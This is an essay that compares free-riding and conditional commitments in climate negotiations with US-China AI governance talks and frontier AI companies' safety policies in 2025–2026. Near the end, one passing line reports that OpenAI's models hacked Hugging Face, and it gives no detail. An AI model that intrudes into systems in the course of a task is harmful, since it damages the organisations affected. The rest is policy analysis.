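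If countries have similar costs, a government that discovers that emissions cuts are cheap can show this by making them. Other governments then learn that their own cuts would be cheap too, and do more. Brandt and Nannerup (2013) apply the same idea to damage from warming. A government that spends heavily on climate policy before the talks shows that it expects serious harm, and that may persuade others to cut.

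A weakness of this argument for leadership is that the government most likely to go first is the one that expects the biggest response, and it has probably overestimated that response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the prize. The EU in 2009 seems a fair example.

The economist Bård Harstad points to another disadvantage of moving early. A country that has already built wind farms can manage with a smaller emission allowance, so other countries will press it to accept one in the next round of talks. A government that foresees this will build fewer wind farms. Kyoto gave governments some reason to worry, since it based allowances on past emissions.

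### "I will if you will"

A conditional commitment should avoid most of these problems, because a country that offers one still has something to trade. But the offer has to be worth something to the other side. Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, estimated how much cuts by one big emitter would lower the cost of cutting for the rest. Every emitter's cut made it cheaper for the others to act, which widened the range of deals they could accept, but the savings were too small to change anyone's policy by much. Emissions trading could lower the total cost further, but it would also move money between countries. And in domestic politics, powerful groups that stood to lose had more influence than their share of the total cost would justify.

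Bréchet and colleagues tested the EU's actual offer to raise its emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other rich countries did the same. Their model adds up the value of each region's consumption over 300 years, after subtracting the cost of emissions cuts and climate damage. The total for the United States was 1,411 trillion dollars if it stayed out while Europe cut by 20%, and 1,370 trillion, about 3% less, if it joined in a 30% cut. Its partners could not have paid it enough to join without ending up worse off themselves. The enlarged group's total was 2,804 trillion, so giving the United States 1,411 trillion would have left the others with 1,393 trillion, less than the 1,417 trillion they would have had without it.

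A harsher threat and a smaller target might have worked better. If the Europeans and their partners had threatened to stop cooperating altogether, the enlarged group could have held together with a promise to keep emissions at their 1990 level. With only the EU's milder threat to fall back to a 20% cut, the joint limit would have had to be 25% *above* the 1990 level. When Bréchet and colleagues assumed that warming would hurt the United States more and other regions less, the harsher threat was enough to hold the group to a 15% cut.

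These numbers rest on cost and damage estimates from the 1990s, so the exact values are unreliable, but the comparison between the threats is more useful. Europe had already made its 20% cut law, so few governments would have believed a threat to abandon it. This is the clearest case in the record of a party losing bargaining power by binding itself first, although that power would have secured only a modest treaty.

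The condition itself was also hard to define. The EU wanted other rich countries to make "comparable" cuts, and PBL's *Exploring comparable post-2012 reduction efforts for Annex I countries* calculated what this might mean in six ways. Under one, each country would spend the same share of its GDP, and under another, each would keep cutting until the last tonne cost the same to cut everywhere. A carbon-heavy economy would usually have to spend a larger share of its income under the second method, so each government could pick the definition that suited it. In January 2010, after Copenhagen, the EU repeated the offer in much the same terms, according to Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010).

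Vague terms can also make governments promise less. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) argue in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* that ambiguous terms lead governments to make cautious pledges, which they then find easy to keep. Some countries with ambiguous targets would promise more if the terms were clearer.

Economists have tested conditional promises in laboratory games, in which players can keep their money or pay some of it into a common fund that benefits everyone. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, grouped one leader with three followers and let the leader make a conditional promise. Contributions could rise when the followers had reason to believe the promise and when it greatly affected their earnings. But neither condition helped significantly if the leader stood to gain more than its share from the group's efforts.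 Followers apparently cared about how much the leader gained as well as how much they earned themselves.

In the experiment in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022), players gave conditional promises to a mediator, and contributions rose. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) attributes free-riding to the fact that most national pledges are unconditional. It proposes a similar arrangement under the Paris Agreement, in which countries would make binding promises that depend on one another. But the governments in Paris had refused to let anyone hold them to their promises, as a mediator can do with players in a laboratory.

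Promises may not always need to be binding. Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues (2011), in *Words versus Actions as a Means to Influence Cooperation*, compared groups in which the first player announced a contribution with groups in which the first player had to commit to one. Announcements and commitments raised contributions by about the same amount, but first players named larger sums when they were only making an announcement. The similar effect counts against the theory that non-binding promises are cheap talk. The larger sums are what one would expect if people promise more than they give.

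Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar gap in 2016, when they tested the Paris system of pledges and reviews in a laboratory game. Players whose pledges or contributions were reviewed set higher targets and pledged more, but the review did little to increase what they actually paid. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) found that decentralized voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment. None of these players faced pressure from a coal industry or an election, so the games show how hard cooperation can be even without domestic politics.

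### The wrong dilemma?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the theory of free-riding has influenced climate scholarship far more than the evidence justifies. They derive two predictions from the theory. The first is that governments will act when rivals act and hold back when they don't. The second is that governments will do little or nothing without a treaty to control free-riding.

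They then looked for these patterns in national policy data, archives and interviews with officials, and found little sign of either. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, with or without a treaty. The EU, for example, passed the law creating its carbon market before the Kyoto Protocol became binding.

Their alternative explanation is a domestic fight over who pays. Climate policy costs coal companies, oil producers and their workers a great deal, and helps makers of clean technology and people whom warming would harm. A country acts when the winners have enough power, and stops when the losers regain it. Earlier decisions can also change the balance. For example, a subsidy that creates a solar industry also creates companies that will lobby to keep the subsidy.

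Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the theory of collective action does not make the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. In the example of A and B, each country still cut 10 units without an agreement, because those cuts were worth making for its own benefit. When A cut more, B cut less. So free-riding governments can still adopt plenty of climate policy unilaterally, and they need not copy one another. The sign of free-riding is that both countries would be better off if both cut 12, but neither does.

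This defence seems right, so Europe's carbon market cannot refute the theory. But if free-riding is compatible with action and inaction, and with governments ignoring one another, it cannot explain why some countries act and others do not. Domestic politics explains that better. Canada, for instance, joined Kyoto under one party and left under another, and the United States was outside the treaty both times.

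Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same thing. A senator from a coal state who votes against a treaty, citing China's exemption, may fear Chinese competition or may be protecting coal, and we can't tell which from the vote. A better test would be to offer the senator a treaty that binds China, but nobody has been able to do that.

Domestic politics can explain pledges as well as refusals. Melnick and Smith (2024) model a country in which a Green party and a Brown party compete for votes and set climate targets. A pledge can win votes, and it exposes a later government to international shaming if that government does too little. President Biden made his pledge for 2035 a month before handing over to Donald Trump. It is easier to understand in these terms than as an attempt to get China to cut its emissions.

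### Do voters ask what other countries are doing?

In Kyoto, New Zealand's delegate said that voters in rich countries needed assurance about developing countries' limits, and Obama made much the same point to leaders in Copenhagen. If they were right, we would expect people to support less action at home when they hear that other countries are doing little.

Public support for climate policy mostly doesn't depend on what other countries do, according to the research that Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger review. Tingley and Tomz (2014) asked people in 26 countries and found little evidence that weak efforts abroad lowered support for action at home, though stronger efforts did raise it. Bernauer and Gampfer (2015) and Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) found that other countries' behaviour made very little difference.

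Other surveys had partly different results. A four-country experiment in 2016 found that reciprocity mattered to Norwegians and Swedes but hardly at all to Americans and Canadians. In another experiment, some American adults wanted to cooperate only if others did, but almost no Chinese respondents felt that way. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) found a demand for reciprocity in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This demand seemed to come mainly from a sense of fairness.

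Aklin and colleagues then ran three experiments on conditional pledges, with more than 1,000 people in each country studied, including the United States, China, India, Germany and Brazil. In one, they told people about an imaginary pledge by a foreign country and asked how much their own country should cut emissions. The pledge was either conditional or unconditional, and either larger or smaller than the cut the person had originally wanted. Only larger, unconditional pledges made people want their own country to do more, and the effect was slight. Conditional pledges had no detectable effect.

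In another experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology for cutting emissions. They generally preferred a country that made an entirely unconditional pledge to one that promised little on its own and more in return for help. Many developing countries have made the second kind of pledge under the Paris Agreement. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people may take the condition as a sign that a country is not serious.

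The last experiment asked people to choose between two pledges for their own country. They generally preferred unconditional pledges up to the level the survey described as necessary to prevent damaging climate change. Beyond that level, they preferred some of the extra effort to depend on what other countries did. The EU's Copenhagen offer had the same general form. Such an offer may therefore be better at reassuring voters at home than at influencing voters abroad.

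The surveys posed hypothetical choices long after Kyoto, and people who support a cut in a survey do not have to pay for it. Still, the results make it doubtful that ordinary voters were the main reason governments insisted on reciprocity. Those who pressed American senators in 1997 cited figures on jobs and growth from a union federation and economic consultants. Coal miners and steel companies cared much more than the average voter about what a treaty would cost them, and they had a much better reason to ask about China.

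### Which pattern fits which events

The final bargaining in Kyoto comes closest to the free-rider pattern, in which countries accept limits only if others do too. The EU would not make its proposed 15% cut alone, and the United States and Japan raised their targets in the last two days while watching each other. The entry-into-force threshold served the same purpose by letting rich countries ratify without being bound alone. Harstad (2022) contrasts these conditional concessions with the separate pledges of the Paris Agreement, which lead to smaller cuts in the paper's model.

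Europe's later behaviour is harder to explain. Bréchet and colleagues calculate that the unilateral 20% target made the Kyoto group as a whole slightly worse off, even counting the damage it would avoid. On those numbers, Europe did more than its own interest required and more than a free-rider would. It may have hoped to set an example, or its green voters and parties may have been stronger than its coal companies.

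The assurance pattern, in which governments hold back only until they see someone else move, has the least support. Europe ratified Kyoto, set up a carbon market and wrote a 20% emissions cut into law, which should have led some of the waiting governments to follow. China, India and the United States did not. All three published targets within about a week of each other just before Copenhagen, which fits the pattern slightly better, but none of them then raised its target.

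Senators such as Byrd, Lieberman and Chafee said they would accept limits if developing countries did too. They may have wanted assurance that others would act, or they may have been tempted to free-ride once others had committed. The test would be whether they still voted for American limits after China had bound itself unconditionally, but they never faced that choice.

Other American opponents had domestic reasons. Inhofe would have opposed the treaty whatever China did, Roberts was worried about the price of diesel in Kansas, and Bush dropped his own promise to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. Aklin and Mildenberger describe this kind of conflict. The own-interest pattern requires that the United States as a whole would have gained by cutting emissions alone. Domestic opposition does not prove that, because a country can have powerful groups that would lose from cuts and also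 a national reason to wait.

China and India do not fit any of the three patterns well, because in each pattern both countries are better off if both cut. The Chinese and Indian governments seem to have thought that a binding limit would cost them more than other countries' cuts would bring them. In the original free-rider example, each cut cost the country making it 6 and brought both countries 4 each. If B's cut had cost 9, B would have got 8 − 9 = −1 if both cut and 0 without a deal, so a promise by A to match B's cut would not have persuaded B. But if A had also paid B 1.5, each would have finished with 0.5.

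On this reading, a large enough payment might have persuaded China and India to accept limits. But the Clean Development Mechanism already brought both countries money without requiring them to limit national emissions. A government that accepted a limit would have risked losing some of that income, so it would have wanted a larger payment to agree.

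## Are governments and AI companies refusing limits until their rivals accept them?

American officials often argue that slowing down AI would help China, much as senators argued in 1997 that Kyoto would send jobs there. But the Trump administration also rejects international limits for reasons that would still apply if China agreed to limits. Chinese officials talk more about access to technology than about waiting for the United States to accept limits, and neither government seems to have offered to limit frontier AI if the other does. Companies are more explicit about their rivals, and some of their safety policies let them relax or decline to adopt a safeguard if competitors don't match it.

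The table sorts the main statements and acts of 2025 and 2026 by the reason behind them.

| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing limits because a rival would gain | The US vice-president's worry that China would not pause (May 2025); President Trump's reluctance to risk the American lead (September 2026) | Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause alone (February 2026) |
| Offering limits if a rival accepts them | No clear example for frontier AI | The head of Google DeepMind's support for a pause if everyone joined (January 2026) |
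| Accepting limits regardless | The EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI, China's rules for public AI services | Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from training (October 2026) |
| Rejecting limits on other grounds | The American rejection of global AI governance; China's objection to controls that withhold technology | Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice (July 2025) |

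### The American argument about China

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. This is an objection to the United States accepting limits before China does, and it does not rule out a deal in which both countries pause.

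Trump's position leaves less room for limits. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*), though he was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). Later that month he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

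Trump sounded more flexible in November, just after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in what CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) calls "an extraordinary midterm repudiation". The Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社) reported in *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) that he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not make the United States fall behind, and that he would work on them with Democrats on that condition.

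A government may refuse limits because it wants to stay ahead, even if its rival would accept them too. Suppose American models were eight months ahead and both countries agreed never to go beyond what those models could already do. China would catch up eight months later. An American government that was only waiting for China to accept limits would take that deal, but one that wanted to keep its lead would not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, seems closer to the second position. He said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

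The administration has not always treated China's progress as the greatest danger. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for giving the US government a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. By November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Reuters quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese orders were few.

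Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against booming markets, has a different explanation. He thinks Trump opposes a slowdown because building AI infrastructure is holding up the American economy, Cailianshe reports. Burry is guessing at Trump's motive, and he is known for pessimism about AI companies. But if he is right, Trump would oppose a slowdown even if China agreed to one.

### What a Chinese promise would not change

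On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration placed no limits on anyone, so China gave up little by signing. Still, the United States was not holding out for China's signature, since China had already signed.

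The administration objects to international bodies partly because of who would write the rules. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House complained that such bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape their standards. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

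This objection would remain even if China consented, because a UN body with power over both countries would still have power over the United States. A deal between only the two governments would avoid the problem, but Trump has also suggested that existing law is enough. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote on the morning of his September summit with Xi Jinping, meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)).

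Congress does not seem to have passed an AI version of the Senate's 1997 demand, one that would make American limits depend on China accepting them too. But some members used a related argument against state limits in 2025. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and other supporters of a large budget bill wanted it to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, partly because they said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

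The 99 votes, like the 95 for Byrd-Hagel, make senators look more united than they were. A compromise had just collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was bound to fail. But enough Republicans cared about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of their own states to defeat the provision, and the argument about China did not change their minds. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to government testing before release, regardless of what China did.

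In December 2025, after the Senate had refused to stop states from regulating AI, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order described the United States as being in a race with adversaries. Senators used the same kind of argument in 1997 to tell a president what kind of climate treaty he should not sign. The argument about China can therefore be used against limits that Americans want to place on themselves, as well as against treaties.

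### What China asks for

The Chinese government is much more supportive of international rules. Its 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* proposed that every country should have an equal right to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation. A year later China launched it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

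Roytburg describes the body as a pitch to the developing world, offering a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries made a similar case about growth in the climate talks, but they could also point to rich countries' past emissions, while the Chinese case on AI is mostly about access.

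The complaint is mainly about American export controls on advanced chips, and loosening them was among Xi's main requests in Washington. In Beijing's view, the United States is already limiting Chinese AI without limiting its own. A mutual cap on frontier models would add to those limits unless the two sides agreed to ease the chip controls in exchange. Chinese commentators also doubt that the controls work. According to Asia Times (2026), they expect further curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency and think the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage.

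China adopted binding domestic rules without waiting for other countries. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are stricter than anything in American federal law, but they mostly control the content AI services show the public, which the Chinese government would want to control whatever the United States did. They exempt research and models not yet offered to the public, so they do not limit how capable a model a company may train.

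The Chinese government also does not appear to want a slowdown. In August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. When Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control, they are not offering to develop it more slowly, even if the United States does so first.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the talks did not resume until 2026.

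When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now coordinating work on AI because they already met often, and the talks would probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

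The dialogue took place on 20 September, during trade talks in New York between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one short sentence at the end. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented this as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But Xi had not asked for a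 slowdown, so the two positions are closer than the article implied.

The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. But on 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. The two governments described the subject of the dialogue somewhat differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence".

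ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but analysts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would not commit to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, the incident channel still had no public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

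On 16 November, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not let strong regulation suppress the technology.

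On 20 November, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much narrower because it leaves out the many smaller decisions armies make, such as which drone to shoot down. Both versions come from the American side. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

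Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but by early December neither government seems to have announced whether a separate meeting took place in November, who took part, what they discussed or what came of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has made public anything from these talks that legally binds it to limit AI. Each country could also want the two results for its own sake. A government has good reason to keep its own generals in charge of its weapons whatever its rival does, and it benefits from being warned when a foreign AI system goes wrong. Both results are therefore closest to the own-interest pattern in the climate examples. They may build some trust, but they are little evidence of whether either country would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

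### Has either government offered a mutual limit?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed a mutual limit on frontier AI, such as a joint pause or a shared cap on the computing power used to train a model. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding are mutual, but they cover military uses of AI and don't limit how powerful a model either country can build.

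This makes it hard to believe that the American government is only waiting for China. If its only objection were that China could carry on, it could offer to stop when China stopped, without being bound if China refused. It might have a serious reason not to make that offer if it thought nobody could check China's compliance, but Trump has not said that he would accept limits if someone could check them. He has said that he wants to keep the lead and will not allow strong regulation.

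China has not made the offer either. It could have tested Vance's argument by proposing a pause that would begin only when both countries had accepted it. Its silence suggests that it does not want a pause, at least while it is behind and short of chips. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Their rhetoric supports this, but a government can blame a rival without wanting that rival to accept limits.

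### The Paris Call and the UN's appeal

Smaller groups have made commitments without the two largest powers, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

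OpenAI and Anthropic signed the call even though Google, one of their closest competitors, did not. This is only slight evidence against the idea that companies never move before their rivals, because the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and lets each company decide when testing is appropriate. Missing signatures are also poor evidence of motive. The United States had rejected global governance of AI long before November, so its absence can be explained without reference to China.

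Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding, and Kratsios and Trump had already refused roughly what he proposed. China, however, has long said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. If governments do start negotiating, the talks would show whether China will accept specific limits as readily as it accepts general principles.

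### What company policies say about rivals

Several leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they require before training or releasing a model that has them. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover the possibility that a competitor will be less careful.

| Policy | What depends on competitors | What limits the exception |
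|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version of February 2026 | Anthropic separates the safeguards it will adopt alone from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry | It would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version of April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection | It must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer |
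| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version of February 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones | It sets no minimum like OpenAI's |

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that there was little sense in making commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

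This is the same objection as in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, but Anthropic raised it after binding itself first and then changing its mind. Canada similarly withdrew from Kyoto after committing to a target, though it had barely tried to meet that target, while Anthropic kept many of its safeguards.

OpenAI's clause is a little different because it lets the company cut its safeguards when someone else has been careless, on the theory that its own caution no longer prevents much harm. A free-rider would be most tempted to cut them when everyone else was careful, because it could save money while others kept the world safe. The clause is therefore closer to the assurance pattern, in which a lone effort achieves little. It also resembles New Zealand's proposal in Kyoto, which would have released developing countries from their promise if the rich ones had failed to keep theirs.

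The danger is that companies weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep its promise to stay more protective. A third company could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards. The requirement not to raise the overall risk should stop OpenAI well before 4, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that requirement.

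Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. A California law in effect since January 2026 gives the policies slightly more force. It requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that makes an important change to its policy must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not specify how strict the policy has to be, so a clause about competitors is legal.

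### Leaders who would stop if others did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. He said he thought so. This is about as close as any industry leader has come to a conditional commitment, but he did not specify what would count as a pause, who would have to join, or how Google would know that they had.

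Amodei told the same forum that he would prefer a slower pace too. He thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach because China was building the same technology at a similar speed. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out. By this account, Anthropic has an assurance problem with Google and a harder problem with China.

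By September 2026 Amodei had gone further and called publicly for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for pacing AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Both men addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that competition leaves a company no choice.

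There are reasons to discount what they said. In the laboratory games on cooperation, people promised more when they were only making announcements than when they had to commit themselves, and their statements were only announcements. Roytburg also points out that testing, verification and a coordinated pace would be easiest for a few rich companies to manage. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told the council he was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. He said the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they turned to an open Chinese one.

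Still, these companies were asking governments for an international agreement and the American government was saying no, so it would be strange to call the companies the obstacle. Other companies sided with the government. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told NBC that week that he disagreed with the calls for new restraints. In July 2025, Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

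### Limits accepted alone

The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 without waiting for the United States or China. The Act's requirements apply even if other governments do nothing. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. Companies with the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

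Going first on AI was easier for the EU than going first under Kyoto. The law applies to every company that sells in Europe, so an American developer gets no advantage over a French one there. Most of the companies with the most powerful models are American or Chinese, so the EU was largely limiting foreign companies. European companies that use AI were more exposed to separate rules on risky uses such as hiring and lending. In November 2025 the commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, amid complaints that they were hurting Europe's competitiveness and that the technical standards were not ready. It left the duties for the most powerful models in place.

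California also regulated AI without waiting for others, although it is home to many of the companies concerned and had more to lose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December, days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws. Neither state made its rules conditional on China or other states adopting similar ones. But both laws mostly require developers to publish policies and report incidents, which burdens a large developer far less than delaying a model would.

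The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a limit on its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the model in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to reduce misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

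The cut was modest, and a model that scores 81% can still do a lot of damage. But Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and after that it could not have added a safeguard or taken the model back, so changing the training was one of the few ways it could limit the model. The change does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's competitive position much. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among openly available models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

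## How far does the climate comparison carry over to AI?

The climate talks explain fairly well why a government might refuse to accept limits on AI first, but they are a poorer guide to what would change its mind. A country that cuts its emissions alone still prevents some warming, and evidence from Europe suggests that it need not lose much industry. If it stopped developing frontier AI alone, it might lose its lead and delay a dangerous system by only a few months. How much that matters depends on what governments believe about AI, and two governments with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

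### Who draws the comparison, and who doubts it

A week after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) warned future summits against repeating Kyoto's mistake over China. In Perlo's account, Kyoto exempted China, American politicians saw that their economy would suffer, and the treaty failed because the United States did not ratify it. He also wants governments to start work on binding AI agreements before scientists agree about the risks, as they did on climate in 1995. Following both pieces of advice would be hard, because a binding treaty would need 67 votes in the US Senate, and many senators had objections to Kyoto that a Chinese promise to limit emissions would not have removed. Perlo also concedes that the dispute over China's status never involved national security in the way that AI does.

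Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, prefers the Paris Agreement as a model in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She would combine voluntary, regularly updated commitments with the testing, limits and verification found in nuclear treaties. Under her proposal, political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. But governments joined the Paris Agreement largely because nobody could impose such consequences on them.

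Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful about both models. Self-set pledges let countries promise too little, while the countries that create most of the risk may stay out of a stricter agreement, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto. The article still argues that a broad agreement would be valuable as a sign that diplomacy is possible.

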